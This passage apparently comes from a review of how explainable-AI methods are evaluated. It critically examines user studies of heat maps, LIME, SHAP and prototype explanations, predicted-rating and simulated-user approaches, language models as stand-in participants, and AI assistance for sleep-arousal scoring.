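Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a new image x. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The prediction only has to match the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong.

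In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. On one task, after the first five examples, people shown Grad-CAM explanations predicted correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people shown no explanations. The ratio of these two accuracies, called Utility-5, is 1.39. After 10 and 15 examples, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.34. Colin and colleagues summarize the three ratios in a single Utility score based on the area under the curve, which was 1.34 for this task.

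They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, with some 30 people per condition:

- To detect a bias, people learned to predict a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.
- To learn an expert's strategy, they predicted a classifier that told two plant families apart by their leaves. Colin and colleagues chose families that people could not separate by the shape of the leaf.
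- To understand failures, they predicted whether ResNet50 would label an animal a kit fox or a red fox. Half of the predictions they saw were wrong.

The table shows the Utility scores. Scores are in bold where people did significantly better than without explanations. The control is a map of visually striking areas that does not depend on the classifier.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
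|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Saliency tied for last place among the six methods on huskies and wolves and tied for first on leaves. The order on leaves is uncertain because Saliency and Grad-CAM differ there by about 2 points of accuracy, and chance alone could produce a gap of 4. Grad-CAM's 7.5-point lead over Occlusion on huskies and wolves is more convincing.

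The scores are hard to compare between tasks because they are ratios. Without explanations, people predicted the leaf classifier's output correctly about 75% of the time, so no method could have scored above 1.33. They were right 62% of the time on huskies and wolves, which made the limit 1.62.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control scored below 1 on two tasks. But on the husky and wolf task the difference was only about 3 points of accuracy, which could be due to chance, and on the leaf task the control scored slightly above 1.

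The study compared each method's Utility on each task with its faithfulness, measured by a deletion test. On huskies and wolves and on leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. On foxes, every method failed, and no pattern in the faithfulness scores could explain why. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that deletion scores depend on choices such as the replacement value, but these results do not support choosing a heat map for users by its deletion score.

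### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues first considered whether the maps that failed were too complicated. They estimated each map's complexity by how well a standard image format compressed it. Simpler maps were more useful on one task, but the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

Their preferred explanation is that a heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a map marks the background of a wolf photograph, viewers can easily see that the evidence was snow, but if it marks a fox's ears, they can't tell whether the ears' width, colour or angle mattered. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and for foxes the regions looked very similar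 with every method.

The explanation is plausible, but the strong correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the points come from only three tasks, which differ in more than visual similarity. The husky classifier followed one simple rule, which its training images had been chosen to produce. ResNet50 had learned 1,000 classes, and its errors on foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. People without explanations predicted its output correctly 58.8% of the time after both five and 15 examples, so they seem to have learned nothing either. Comparing a simple and a complicated rule for the same two species would help separate the effect of the rule's complexity from that of visual similarity.

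The dog experiment suggests that showing people what to look for is not always enough. Similar photographs show a breed's actual features, but they did not help lay people reject wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues report that the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one, so people would have needed to know which small difference mattered.

### Masked faces and a later comparison

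In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) reduced photographs of happy and angry faces to the pixels that a heat map ranked highest, keeping from 5% to 60% of the image. Then 62 people and the classifier that the maps were meant to explain judged the emotion from those pixels.

People were most accurate with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, less accurate with those chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, and least accurate with those chosen by the plain gradient. This order was stable, and the differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The classifier's accuracy did not rank the methods consistently, and at some mask sizes it was highest with the plain gradient.

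Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic metrics do not represent what matters to people. However, their participants had to recognize an expression, not understand or check the classifier. Guided Backpropagation traces edges around the mouth and eyes, which would help anyone recognize a smile, whatever parts of the image the classifier had used. The stable human ranking may therefore reflect only how recognizable each method makes the face.

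A more recent experiment used a task closer to the purpose of an explanation, and Guided Backpropagation no longer ranked first with people. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. The participants, mostly graduates in information technology, estimated how accurate an image classifier was and predicted which images it would label correctly. They also rated their trust and satisfaction, and the researchers computed metrics of faithfulness, stability, complexity and agreement with drawn boxes.

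| Type of test | Best method |
|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | No difference |
| Users' ability to judge the classifier | Grad-CAM |
| Automatic metrics | Guided Backpropagation |

Some of the metrics were related to how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy, but often in the opposite direction from expected. Before the experiment, Kares and colleagues predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do best with it.

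### Heat maps compared with prototypes

Deletion tests and drawn boxes work only for explanations that mark pixels. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compares kinds of explanation by giving people the same tasks with each. The team tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that builds its heat maps as part of making a prediction. They also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of an image to prototypes, small patches of training photographs that are typical of a class. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

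In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct one. The tests didn't show class names, and most used bird species, so people had to rely on the explanations. Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants. The table shows the results for birds.

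| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct class chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 32.8% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 42.4% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Grad-CAM did best in that column, but people rejected fewer wrong predictions when they saw a single Grad-CAM map than with any other method. A team would therefore rank Grad-CAM first at exposing errors if its users compare several explanations, and last if they see one at a time.

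When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The strong result for correct predictions doesn't hold in these cases, where users most need help. Kim and colleagues also compared people's answers on Grad-CAM maps with three scores based on bounding boxes, including the Pointing Game, and found no meaningful relation.

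Kim and colleagues made the explanations manageable by giving each method its own screen and leaving out parts of the more complicated ones. A full ProtoTree explanation can take ten steps, but participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of an explanation's quality and that removing it favours complicated methods. The objection is fair if users would see the full explanation, though a product designer would probably simplify it too. Even with simplified explanations, the ProtoPNet sessions averaged 13.6 minutes, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM.

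Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would give up a model with explanations only if the alternative was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in a low-risk use and 10.9 in a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding lower after they learned how they had scored.

### Predicting people's ratings

Many researchers still rely on ratings. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) evaluates heat maps by asking 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information and made them trust the classifier. Collecting ratings for every new method is slow, so Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a model to predict them. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026) describes their system, PASTA.

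The dataset contains about 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, on 1,000 images from four datasets. Besides heat maps, the explanations include lists of concepts that a classifier used. Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale. All the ratings came from just 24 people, about 26,000 each, so they represent few people's preferences.

To score a heat map, PASTA lays it over the photograph and passes the result through a vision-language model, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers. A small network then uses these numbers and the class label to predict the most common of the five ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. For each question, the table gives the rank correlation with the actual ratings for the best of four versions of PASTA and for one random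 annotator.

| Question | PASTA | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| How much does it change when the image changes slightly? | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| How much does it change when the image changes a lot? | 0.22 | 0.79 |

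The annotators' figures are somewhat too high because each annotator's own rating helped determine the most common rating. Even so, PASTA predicts the ratings only roughly on the first two questions and poorly on the others. Its typical error on the first question is about one point on the five-point scale.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested whether choosing explanations by predicted rating makes them less faithful. For each image, they selected the explanation with the highest predicted answer to the first question. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance a map gives to groups of pixels and the effect of removing them. The average was 0.0627 for the selected explanations and 0.0579 for all of them. They take this as confirmation that explanations can be rated higher without being less faithful. But both values are close to zero, so the result mainly shows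 that the selected explanations were about as unfaithful by this metric as the full set.

PASTA cannot detect an unfaithful map because its input does not include the classifier. It would give the same score to two classifiers that used different evidence if both had the same map and label. The team also used PASTA to adjust RISE, which builds a heat map from the classifier's scores for randomly masked copies of an image. When they replaced those scores entirely with PASTA's predicted ratings, the maps marked irrelevant areas and omitted relevant ones. They warn that such maps do not account for the model's actual behaviour.

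### Predicted ratings in place of task success

A predicted rating could stand in for a user study only if it predicted the real rating and the real rating predicted success at the task. PASTA's correlation with real ratings is about 0.5 on its best questions. If real ratings also had a correlation of 0.5 with task success, and PASTA was related to success only through the ratings, its correlation with success would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The experiment by Kares and colleagues gives little reason to assume that ratings predict success even that well, because its ratings didn't separate methods that differed in how much they helped.

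For some tasks, the ratings could favor less useful maps. In PASTA's first question, annotators judge whether an explanation matches how they would explain the class, which measures plausibility. A map that marks the snow behind a wolf should therefore get a low rating, yet such maps helped people predict the biased classifier's behavior in the husky task. A team that kept only the maps with the highest predicted ratings would discard the evidence of the bias.

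Guided Backpropagation shows a similar mismatch. PASTA gives its maps an average score of 1.85 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for Grad-CAM, but people recognized masked faces best with Guided Backpropagation. The images and tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a method with a low predicted rating can still do well on some tasks.

Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that PASTA may miss task-specific needs and that some uses may still require studies with people. PASTA's predictions are better suited to tasks such as finding maps that people are likely to consider implausible before a researcher designs the user study. Colin and colleagues have published their data and software, so researchers could test PASTA by scoring the heat maps from the three tasks and comparing the predicted ratings with Utility.

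## Simulated users on three tasks

PASTA predicts how people would rate an explanation, whereas a simulated user attempts the person's task. A simulated user is a trained model or AI agent that works with the information a person would see, and researchers score how well it does the task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed SimEvals, a general procedure for evaluating explanations with simulated users, and compared simulated users with people on three tasks.

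### Training an agent to do the task

The procedure follows the plan of a user study:

1. Choose the question that participants will answer, and a rule that gives the correct answer. For the fraud alert, the question is whether the transaction was fraudulent, and the shop's records supply the answer.
2. Generate many examples of exactly what a participant would see, such as a transaction, its score and a SHAP explanation, and attach the correct answer to each.
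3. Train a machine-learning model, the agent, to predict the answer from this information.
4. Measure the agent's accuracy on new examples.

The researcher trains a separate agent for each explanation method, plus one that gets no explanation. If the agent given LIME's explanations is much more accurate than the others, those explanations contain information about the answer that the other methods' explanations lack.

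Some earlier tests used agents that followed a fixed rule, such as always changing the feature with the largest attribution, so the researcher had to know in advance how to use the explanation. A SimEvals agent learns this from examples, as participants do in the practice round of a user study. However, it learns from the correct answers rather than people's answers, so it doesn't imitate a person. Its accuracy shows how much someone could learn from an explanation once they had learned to use it well.

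### Results for agents and people

The first task was forward simulation, in which participants predicted a model's output. The model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The results for people came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, which tested LIME and Anchors. Anchors gives a rule, such as a range of ages, within which the prediction should stay the same.

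For the other two tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues ran their own studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each study had 80 participants, 20 per condition. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

In the furniture task, participants saw an item's height, length and price, with an attribution for each measurement. They then said whether a longer item would cost more. In the data-error task, they saw plots of the explanations for 1,000 census records and said whether the model's training data contained an error. The researchers had planted the error in half the cases by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as an analyst might do to fill in missing values.

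Both studies included a generalized additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' heights for a given input. Those heights are the explanation. The table gives the accuracy of people and of the agents with the most information, which was 1,000 training examples for the first two tasks and 1,000 records per question for the third.

| Task | Explanation | People | Agent |
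|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 81.9% | 100% |
| | Anchors | 75.8% | 93.7% |
| | None | 70.7% | 88.7% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% |
| | GAM | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| | SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% |
| | None | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| Detect a data error | SHAP | 67.4% | 100% |
| | GAM | 64.4% | 100% |
| | LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| | None (predictions only) | 40.7% | 67.3% |

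In both new studies, the explanations that gave agents a large advantage also helped people. People did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition on the furniture task, and significantly better with either SHAP or GAM than with LIME on the data-error task. The smaller differences between agents did not carry over to people. On the furniture task, for example, the agent with SHAP did slightly better than the agent without explanations, but people did worse with SHAP than without explanations.

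The evidence from forward simulation is weaker. People did significantly better with LIME than without an explanation, but LIME led Anchors by only 6 points, and each figure had a margin of error of more than 8 points. The agent scored perfectly with LIME because the explanation included LIME's own estimate of the model's output, which the agent could copy. When the researchers gave it only LIME's coefficients and 100 training examples, its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 94.7% for Anchors.

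### Why LIME and SHAP changed places

People ranked the three methods in opposite orders on the last two tasks (a rank correlation of −1). LIME was best for the furniture question and worst for finding the data error, while SHAP was the reverse. This happened because LIME and SHAP measure different quantities, and each task needs only one of them.

Suppose that the price of a table is f = 2x, where x is its length, and that the average length is 10. For a table of length 7, SHAP compares the price with the average price:

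φ = 2 × (7 − 10) = −6

The slope is +2, and a table of length 8 costs 2 more. LIME gives roughly this slope because it fits a line to the model's outputs for similar inputs. Someone who reads SHAP's −6 as a slope will wrongly conclude that a longer table would be cheaper. However, −6 is the right answer to why this table is cheaper than average, which the slope alone does not explain.

The prices in the actual study followed curves, which made SHAP even less informative. In half the cases, the price rose with length up to a peak and then fell. Suppose the peak is at 12.5, the price falls by the square of the distance from the peak, and lengths are spread evenly over 5 units on either side. The average fall is then 25/3, or about 8.3, so the SHAP value for length is:

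φ = 8.3 − (length − 12.5)²

Lengths of 11.5 and 13.5 both get a SHAP value of 7.3. Making the item slightly longer raises the price in the first case and lowers it in the second, so a participant can't tell from the SHAP value which will happen. The height of a GAM's curve has the same limitation.

For the data error, the size of a contribution is more useful than a slope. Because the error gives many high earners an age of 38, the model learns to associate that exact age with a high income. In a plot of SHAP values against age, the values at 38 stand out from those at 37 and 39. LIME probably hides this pattern because it summarizes the model's behaviour over a range of ages. SHAP's advantage depends on how many high earners the error affects. The agent always found the error when it affected at least 20% of them, but at 10% its accuracy averaged 82% and varied greatly between runs.

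### What the agents leave out

The agent with LIME answered almost every furniture question correctly, but people averaged 69.4%. Their scores varied widely, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues think many participants learned to use LIME while others never did. The agent's score doesn't show how many people will learn to use LIME or how quickly.

People also bring their own assumptions. In a pilot study, the instructions said that a positive importance score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and they used that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The researchers shortened the instructions for the main study, but participants given SHAP explanations still scored only 41.4% (95% confidence interval about 35% to 48%), below the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have followed a wrong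 rule. An agent trained on the correct answers would not pick up such a rule from the instructions, so its score would be the same with either version.

Agents don't get tired or skip the explanation either, and they can handle far more information. Participants in the pilot struggled with three or more features, so the main study used two, while the fraud model had more than 100.

For these reasons, a high score shows only that an explanation contains useful information. A low score is often more helpful, because people are unlikely to extract information that isn't there. But the agent may also score low because it failed to learn. With 16 examples of LIME on the furniture task, about as many as the participants had for practice, a neural network was right 94.5% of the time and an agent made of decision trees only 48%. With 64 examples, both exceeded 98%. Experts may also know something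 that makes an explanation useful to them but not to the agent.

SimEvals do not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong. An agent would do very well with this system because it would soon learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check candidate methods with faithfulness and stability metrics too.

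The comparison with people also covers few conditions. The agents picked one of three methods on the furniture task and two of three on the data-error task, and random choices would match the human results on both tasks one time in nine. The researchers also tried SimEvals on heat maps for dog photographs, where the task was to detect that a classifier had been trained on wrong labels. An agent given the classifier's predictions was right more than 95% of the time, while agents given heat maps were right 50% to 65% of the time. This fits an earlier study in which people relied on the predictions rather than the heat maps, although the agents given heat maps didn't also receive the predictions.

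### From a technical objective to a target use case

SimEvals developed from a workflow that Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, which distinguishes technical objectives from target use cases. A technical objective is a goal precise enough for an explanation method to optimize, such as finding the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. A target use case is a real problem narrow enough for researchers to score success. Finding out whether an image classifier recognizes tennis rackets by the players who hold them would be suitable, but "debugging an image classifier" is too broad.

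Researchers first define the target use case with the people who have the problem. They then choose methods whose technical objectives seem to fit it, add simpler alternatives such as showing the model's confidence, and evaluate them all. LIME and SHAP have different technical objectives. Chen, Li and colleagues warned against reading SHAP values as the coefficients of a local approximation like LIME's, which is an easy mistake to make with the furniture question.

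Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, divide the evaluation into four stages, from cheap to expensive. They take three from Doshi-Velez and Kim and add simulated users. For the tennis racket problem, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Proxy metric | Check that the prediction changes when the highlighted region does |
| Simulated user | Test whether an algorithm can use the explanations to identify the faulty classifiers |
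| People doing a simplified task | Ask students to find the fault using a few photographs |
| Experts doing the real task | Ask data scientists to identify the faulty classifiers |

A team can drop weak candidates at each stage and save the experts' time for the best ones. But the simulated user needs examples with known answers, so the researchers have to train some classifiers with the fault and some without it. They can't plant a fault they haven't thought of, so the method is better suited to known types of fault than to open-ended debugging. It also works for fraud, where the shop eventually learns most of the answers, but would be hard to apply to a medical decision where nobody ever learns the best outcome.

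### Simulated fraud analysts

Martin and colleagues used the second fraud trial to test SimEvals on a real task. They trained each agent on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 others that the analysts had reviewed with the same explanation method. The table compares the agents' and analysts' regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The researchers' figure for analysts who saw only the score is slightly higher than the 8.9% in the original paper.

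| Information with the transaction | Agent's regret | Analysts' regret |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the agents' or the analysts' results, which Martin and colleagues count as initial evidence for SimEvals. This evidence is weak, because two imprecise tests can easily both show no significant effect. The 90% confidence interval for the agent with only the score ran from 4.7% to 12.7%. Of the four conditions, TreeInterpreter had the lowest regret with agents but the third lowest with analysts. LIME had the highest regret with both, although its transactions also seem to have been the hardest.

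The agents predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did. The fraud score ranked a transaction the analysts treated as fraud above one they did not in 70% to 73% of pairs, depending on the explanation method, and the agents' output did so in 68% to 73%. A shop could not use these agents to predict which transactions its analysts would get wrong.

The agents were more useful for exploring a new study design. Martin and colleagues removed the transaction data, leaving only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by working from only the score and a TreeInterpreter list, but only a trial with analysts could show whether this would work.

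### Language models as participants

A SimEvals agent has to be trained for each task, but a large language model can start from the written instructions a participant would get. The language model may also reproduce some human habits because it learned from text people wrote.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models to repeat a study of causal and counterfactual explanations. The models judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit and whether chemicals were safe. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and whether it could refer to its earlier answers. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test concept-based explanations at a larger scale than studies with people allow. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study but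 cannot replace one.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) provides the broadest comparison for explanations. It adapts five human studies for 14 language models that can also process images. The table shows the average rank correlation across the models.

| Task in the original study | Conditions compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to judge blood alcohol levels | 3 | 0.71 |
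| Decide when to rely on a model's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Say how likely one is to watch a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Improve a medical model by changing its training data | 3 | 0.57 |
| Say how willing one is to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B worst, at 0.31.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. There are only six ways to rank three conditions, and a random ranking would correlate positively with the human one half the time. The loan result measures whether a model is less willing to follow a plan that requires larger changes, as people were, not whether its ratings match theirs. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking, even when the differences between conditions were small. In the blood alcohol study, for example, people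 scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in the control group.

A language model doesn't have to match people's scores to rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues compare it to two inaccurate thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The model is certain to give the human order for explanations i and j if:

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

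Here μ is people's average score with an explanation, and ε is the model's average score minus people's. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher than people with counterfactual explanations and 13 points higher with causal ones. It would then score 73.6% with counterfactual explanations and 74.4% with causal ones, reversing the human ranking, because the 3-point difference in error is larger than the 2.2-point gap between people's scores. Running the model more times would only make this wrong ranking more stable.

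The method is therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly in kind and in their effect on people. Telling LIME from SHAP could be harder, because both give lists of numbers for features. In a text classification task that Kenny and colleagues left out of their main results, the language models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. Kenny and colleagues recommend including a condition without explanations, trying several models and prompts, and testing the best candidates on people.

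### False positives and human calibration

More seriously, simulated participants may respond to differences that people ignore. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models in the behavioural sciences. In the largest attempt, which covered 156 experiments, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

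If both rates applied to the same model, a significant result would be almost no evidence of whether people would show the effect. This matters for explanations because many studies with people find no benefit. A simulation with a language model could show that SHAP helps fraud analysts when it doesn't.

New explanation methods may also be unlike anything in a language model's training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot simulate people in situations that go too far beyond that data. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in an experiment on matching people's writing styles. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating people accurately. Neither paper tested explanations, but both give reasons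 to doubt that success in one study will carry over to another.

Hullman and colleagues consider unadjusted simulations useful for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing between designs, but not for confirming an effect. For that, they favour combining simulated answers with a sample of real ones. Suppose 50 people answer correctly 62% of the time with an explanation, and a language model scores 74% on the same questions. If the model scores 76% on another 5,000 questions of the same kind, a simple correction subtracts the 12-point error to estimate that people would score 64%. The correction requires suitable human data, and it adds little precision if the model's answers are only weakly related to people's.

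In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) give simulated users a similar role in tests of people working with AI. They propose three tiers: standalone benchmarks to screen basic abilities, simulated participants to improve a design quickly, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They warn that current language models probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and diversity. A shop with a dozen explanation methods and three fraud analysts could use simulated users to narrow the list to two or three, then use the analysts' limited time to test those.

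## Sleep scoring and reviewer assignment

Two research teams each designed a user study around one job. In the first, sleep specialists did better with transparent AI help than with opaque help, although the recordings may account for much of the difference. In the second, people did a simplified version of assigning reviewers to papers. SHAP made them less accurate, while highlights designed for the task made them more accurate.

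### Marking arousals in overnight recordings

Sleep clinics record patients' brain waves, breathing, pulse and movements overnight. A trained scorer then marks the arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain waves. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with eight professional scorers, all with at least four years of experience. The scorers marked about three hours of sleep per patient in recordings from a German hospital. The AI was a neural network trained on the same hospital's annotations. It suggested intervals in which an arousal probably began, and scorers could accept a suggestion or add their own marks.

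Opaque help showed only the AI's suggestions. Transparent help also showed the AI's confidence at each moment, the threshold for making a suggestion, and feature attributions for the signals. The attributions came from DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input.

Scorers received each kind of help in two arrangements. In one, they saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other, they first marked the recording alone and then revised their marks with the AI's help, so the first pass also served as the manual condition. The order of the four conditions varied between scorers, but each condition always used the same recording.

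The main outcome was the F1 score, which penalizes both missed arousals and false marks:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false marks + missed)

### The effect of AI help

Kraft and colleagues compared the scorers' marks, both before and after the AI check, with two standards: the hospital's own annotations and a consensus. The consensus was calculated from the scorers' unaided marks and the hospital's annotations, with more weight for the more reliable annotators.

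| | F1 against the hospital's annotations | F1 against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after the AI check | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Change with AI help (95% interval) | 0.13 (0.075 to 0.20) | 0.003 (−0.030 to 0.037) |

The hospital had marked 160 arousals in the two recordings. On average, scorers working alone found 58 of them and made 50 false marks; after the check, they found 88 and made 66 false marks. Measured against the consensus, which contained only 76 arousals, scorers also found more after the check, but their extra false marks cancelled the benefit.

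The AI therefore moved scorers towards the habits of the hospital that had supplied its training data. A clinic that wants its staff to follow that hospital's standard would count this as an improvement. It is unclear whether the diagnoses became more accurate, because the experts' agreement was barely better than chance (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some of the change may also have come from looking at the recording a second time, since the study had no group that revised its marks without AI. Scorers used the check far more often to add marks they had missed than to delete false ones. With opaque help, only one of the eight scorers deleted any.

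### The effect of transparency

The next table uses the hospital's annotations as the standard, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Scorers' F1 divided by AI's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, opaque | 0.74 | 0.58 (0.51–0.65) | 0.78 | 18 min |
| From the start, transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) | 0.84 | 36 min |
| Later check, opaque | 0.75 | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.69 | 38 min |
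| Later check, transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.90 | 66 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 18% overall and 30% in the later check. These percentages refer to the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's, so they depend partly on how well the AI did on each recording. For the later check, the improvement is the product of two ratios:

(0.59 / 0.52) × (0.75 / 0.66) = 1.13 × 1.14, or about 1.29

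Only the first ratio reflects better scoring by people. The other arises because the AI did worse on the recording used for transparent help. When people had help from the start, their F1 was lower with transparent help than with opaque help. Averaged over both arrangements, their F1 was 0.565 with transparent help and 0.55 with opaque help, a much smaller difference than 18%.

Dividing by the AI's score would be fair if the recordings that were harder for the AI were harder for people to the same degree. The scorers' unaided counts give little sign of this. On the two recordings used for the later check, their average error in the number of arousals was 35 before transparent help and 31 before opaque help.

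These unaided counts also allow a fairer test, which compares the same people with and without help on the same recording. The average error fell from 35 to 21 arousals with transparent help and from 31 to 27 with opaque help. Transparency may therefore have helped, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Kraft and colleagues could have separated the effect of transparency from that of the recording by rotating the four recordings among the conditions.

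The transparent display included the AI's confidence as well as feature attributions, so even a clear benefit would not show that the attributions caused it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to rely on it, while detailed explanations made little difference. The sleep scorers rated the confidence display and the attributions for individual arousals almost equally helpful, at 8.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

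Agreeing more with an AI does not always improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI, mostly when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Transparent sessions took about twice as long as opaque ones, partly because the researchers required participants to engage with the explanations. Scorers still preferred transparent help, rating its usefulness at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for opaque help. One scorer said transparency made scoring much faster. That scorer was faster with transparent help than with opaque help when it came from the start, but about half as fast in the later check.

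### Help from the start or as a later check

The timing of the AI's help made little difference to the F1 ratio overall, but a later check seemed much better than help from the start for the total count. Kraft and colleagues divided the AI's error in the count by the scorers' error, and on this measure the later check did about four times as well (95% interval about 1.9 to 6.7).

Differences between the recordings could again be another explanation. Over the full night, the AI counted 58% and 35% too many arousals on the two recordings used for the later check, but only 13% and 10% too many on the other two. Scorers could therefore beat it more easily in the later check. The figures for the three hours they scored may differ.

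Scorers also undercounted less in the later check, by 24 percentage points (14 to 34). This measure still compares different recordings, although it does not divide by the AI's error. Accepting the AI's suggestions would have raised the scorers' counts more in recordings where it suggested more surplus arousals.

Six of the eight scorers preferred having the AI's help from the start, and those sessions took about half as long. But scorers may stop looking for anything the AI has missed. One reviewed only the AI's suggestions, finished in five minutes, and had the most accurate count of any scorer because the AI happened to do well on that recording. The same person also trusted the AI in the later checks, and ended with 311 marks on recordings where the hospital had 160.

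Delaying the AI's advice protects people's independent judgement, but they may then resist good advice. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). The advice can also arrive too late to be used. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested recommendations in simulated medical emergencies. In 103 of 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared.

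### A proxy task for assigning reviewers

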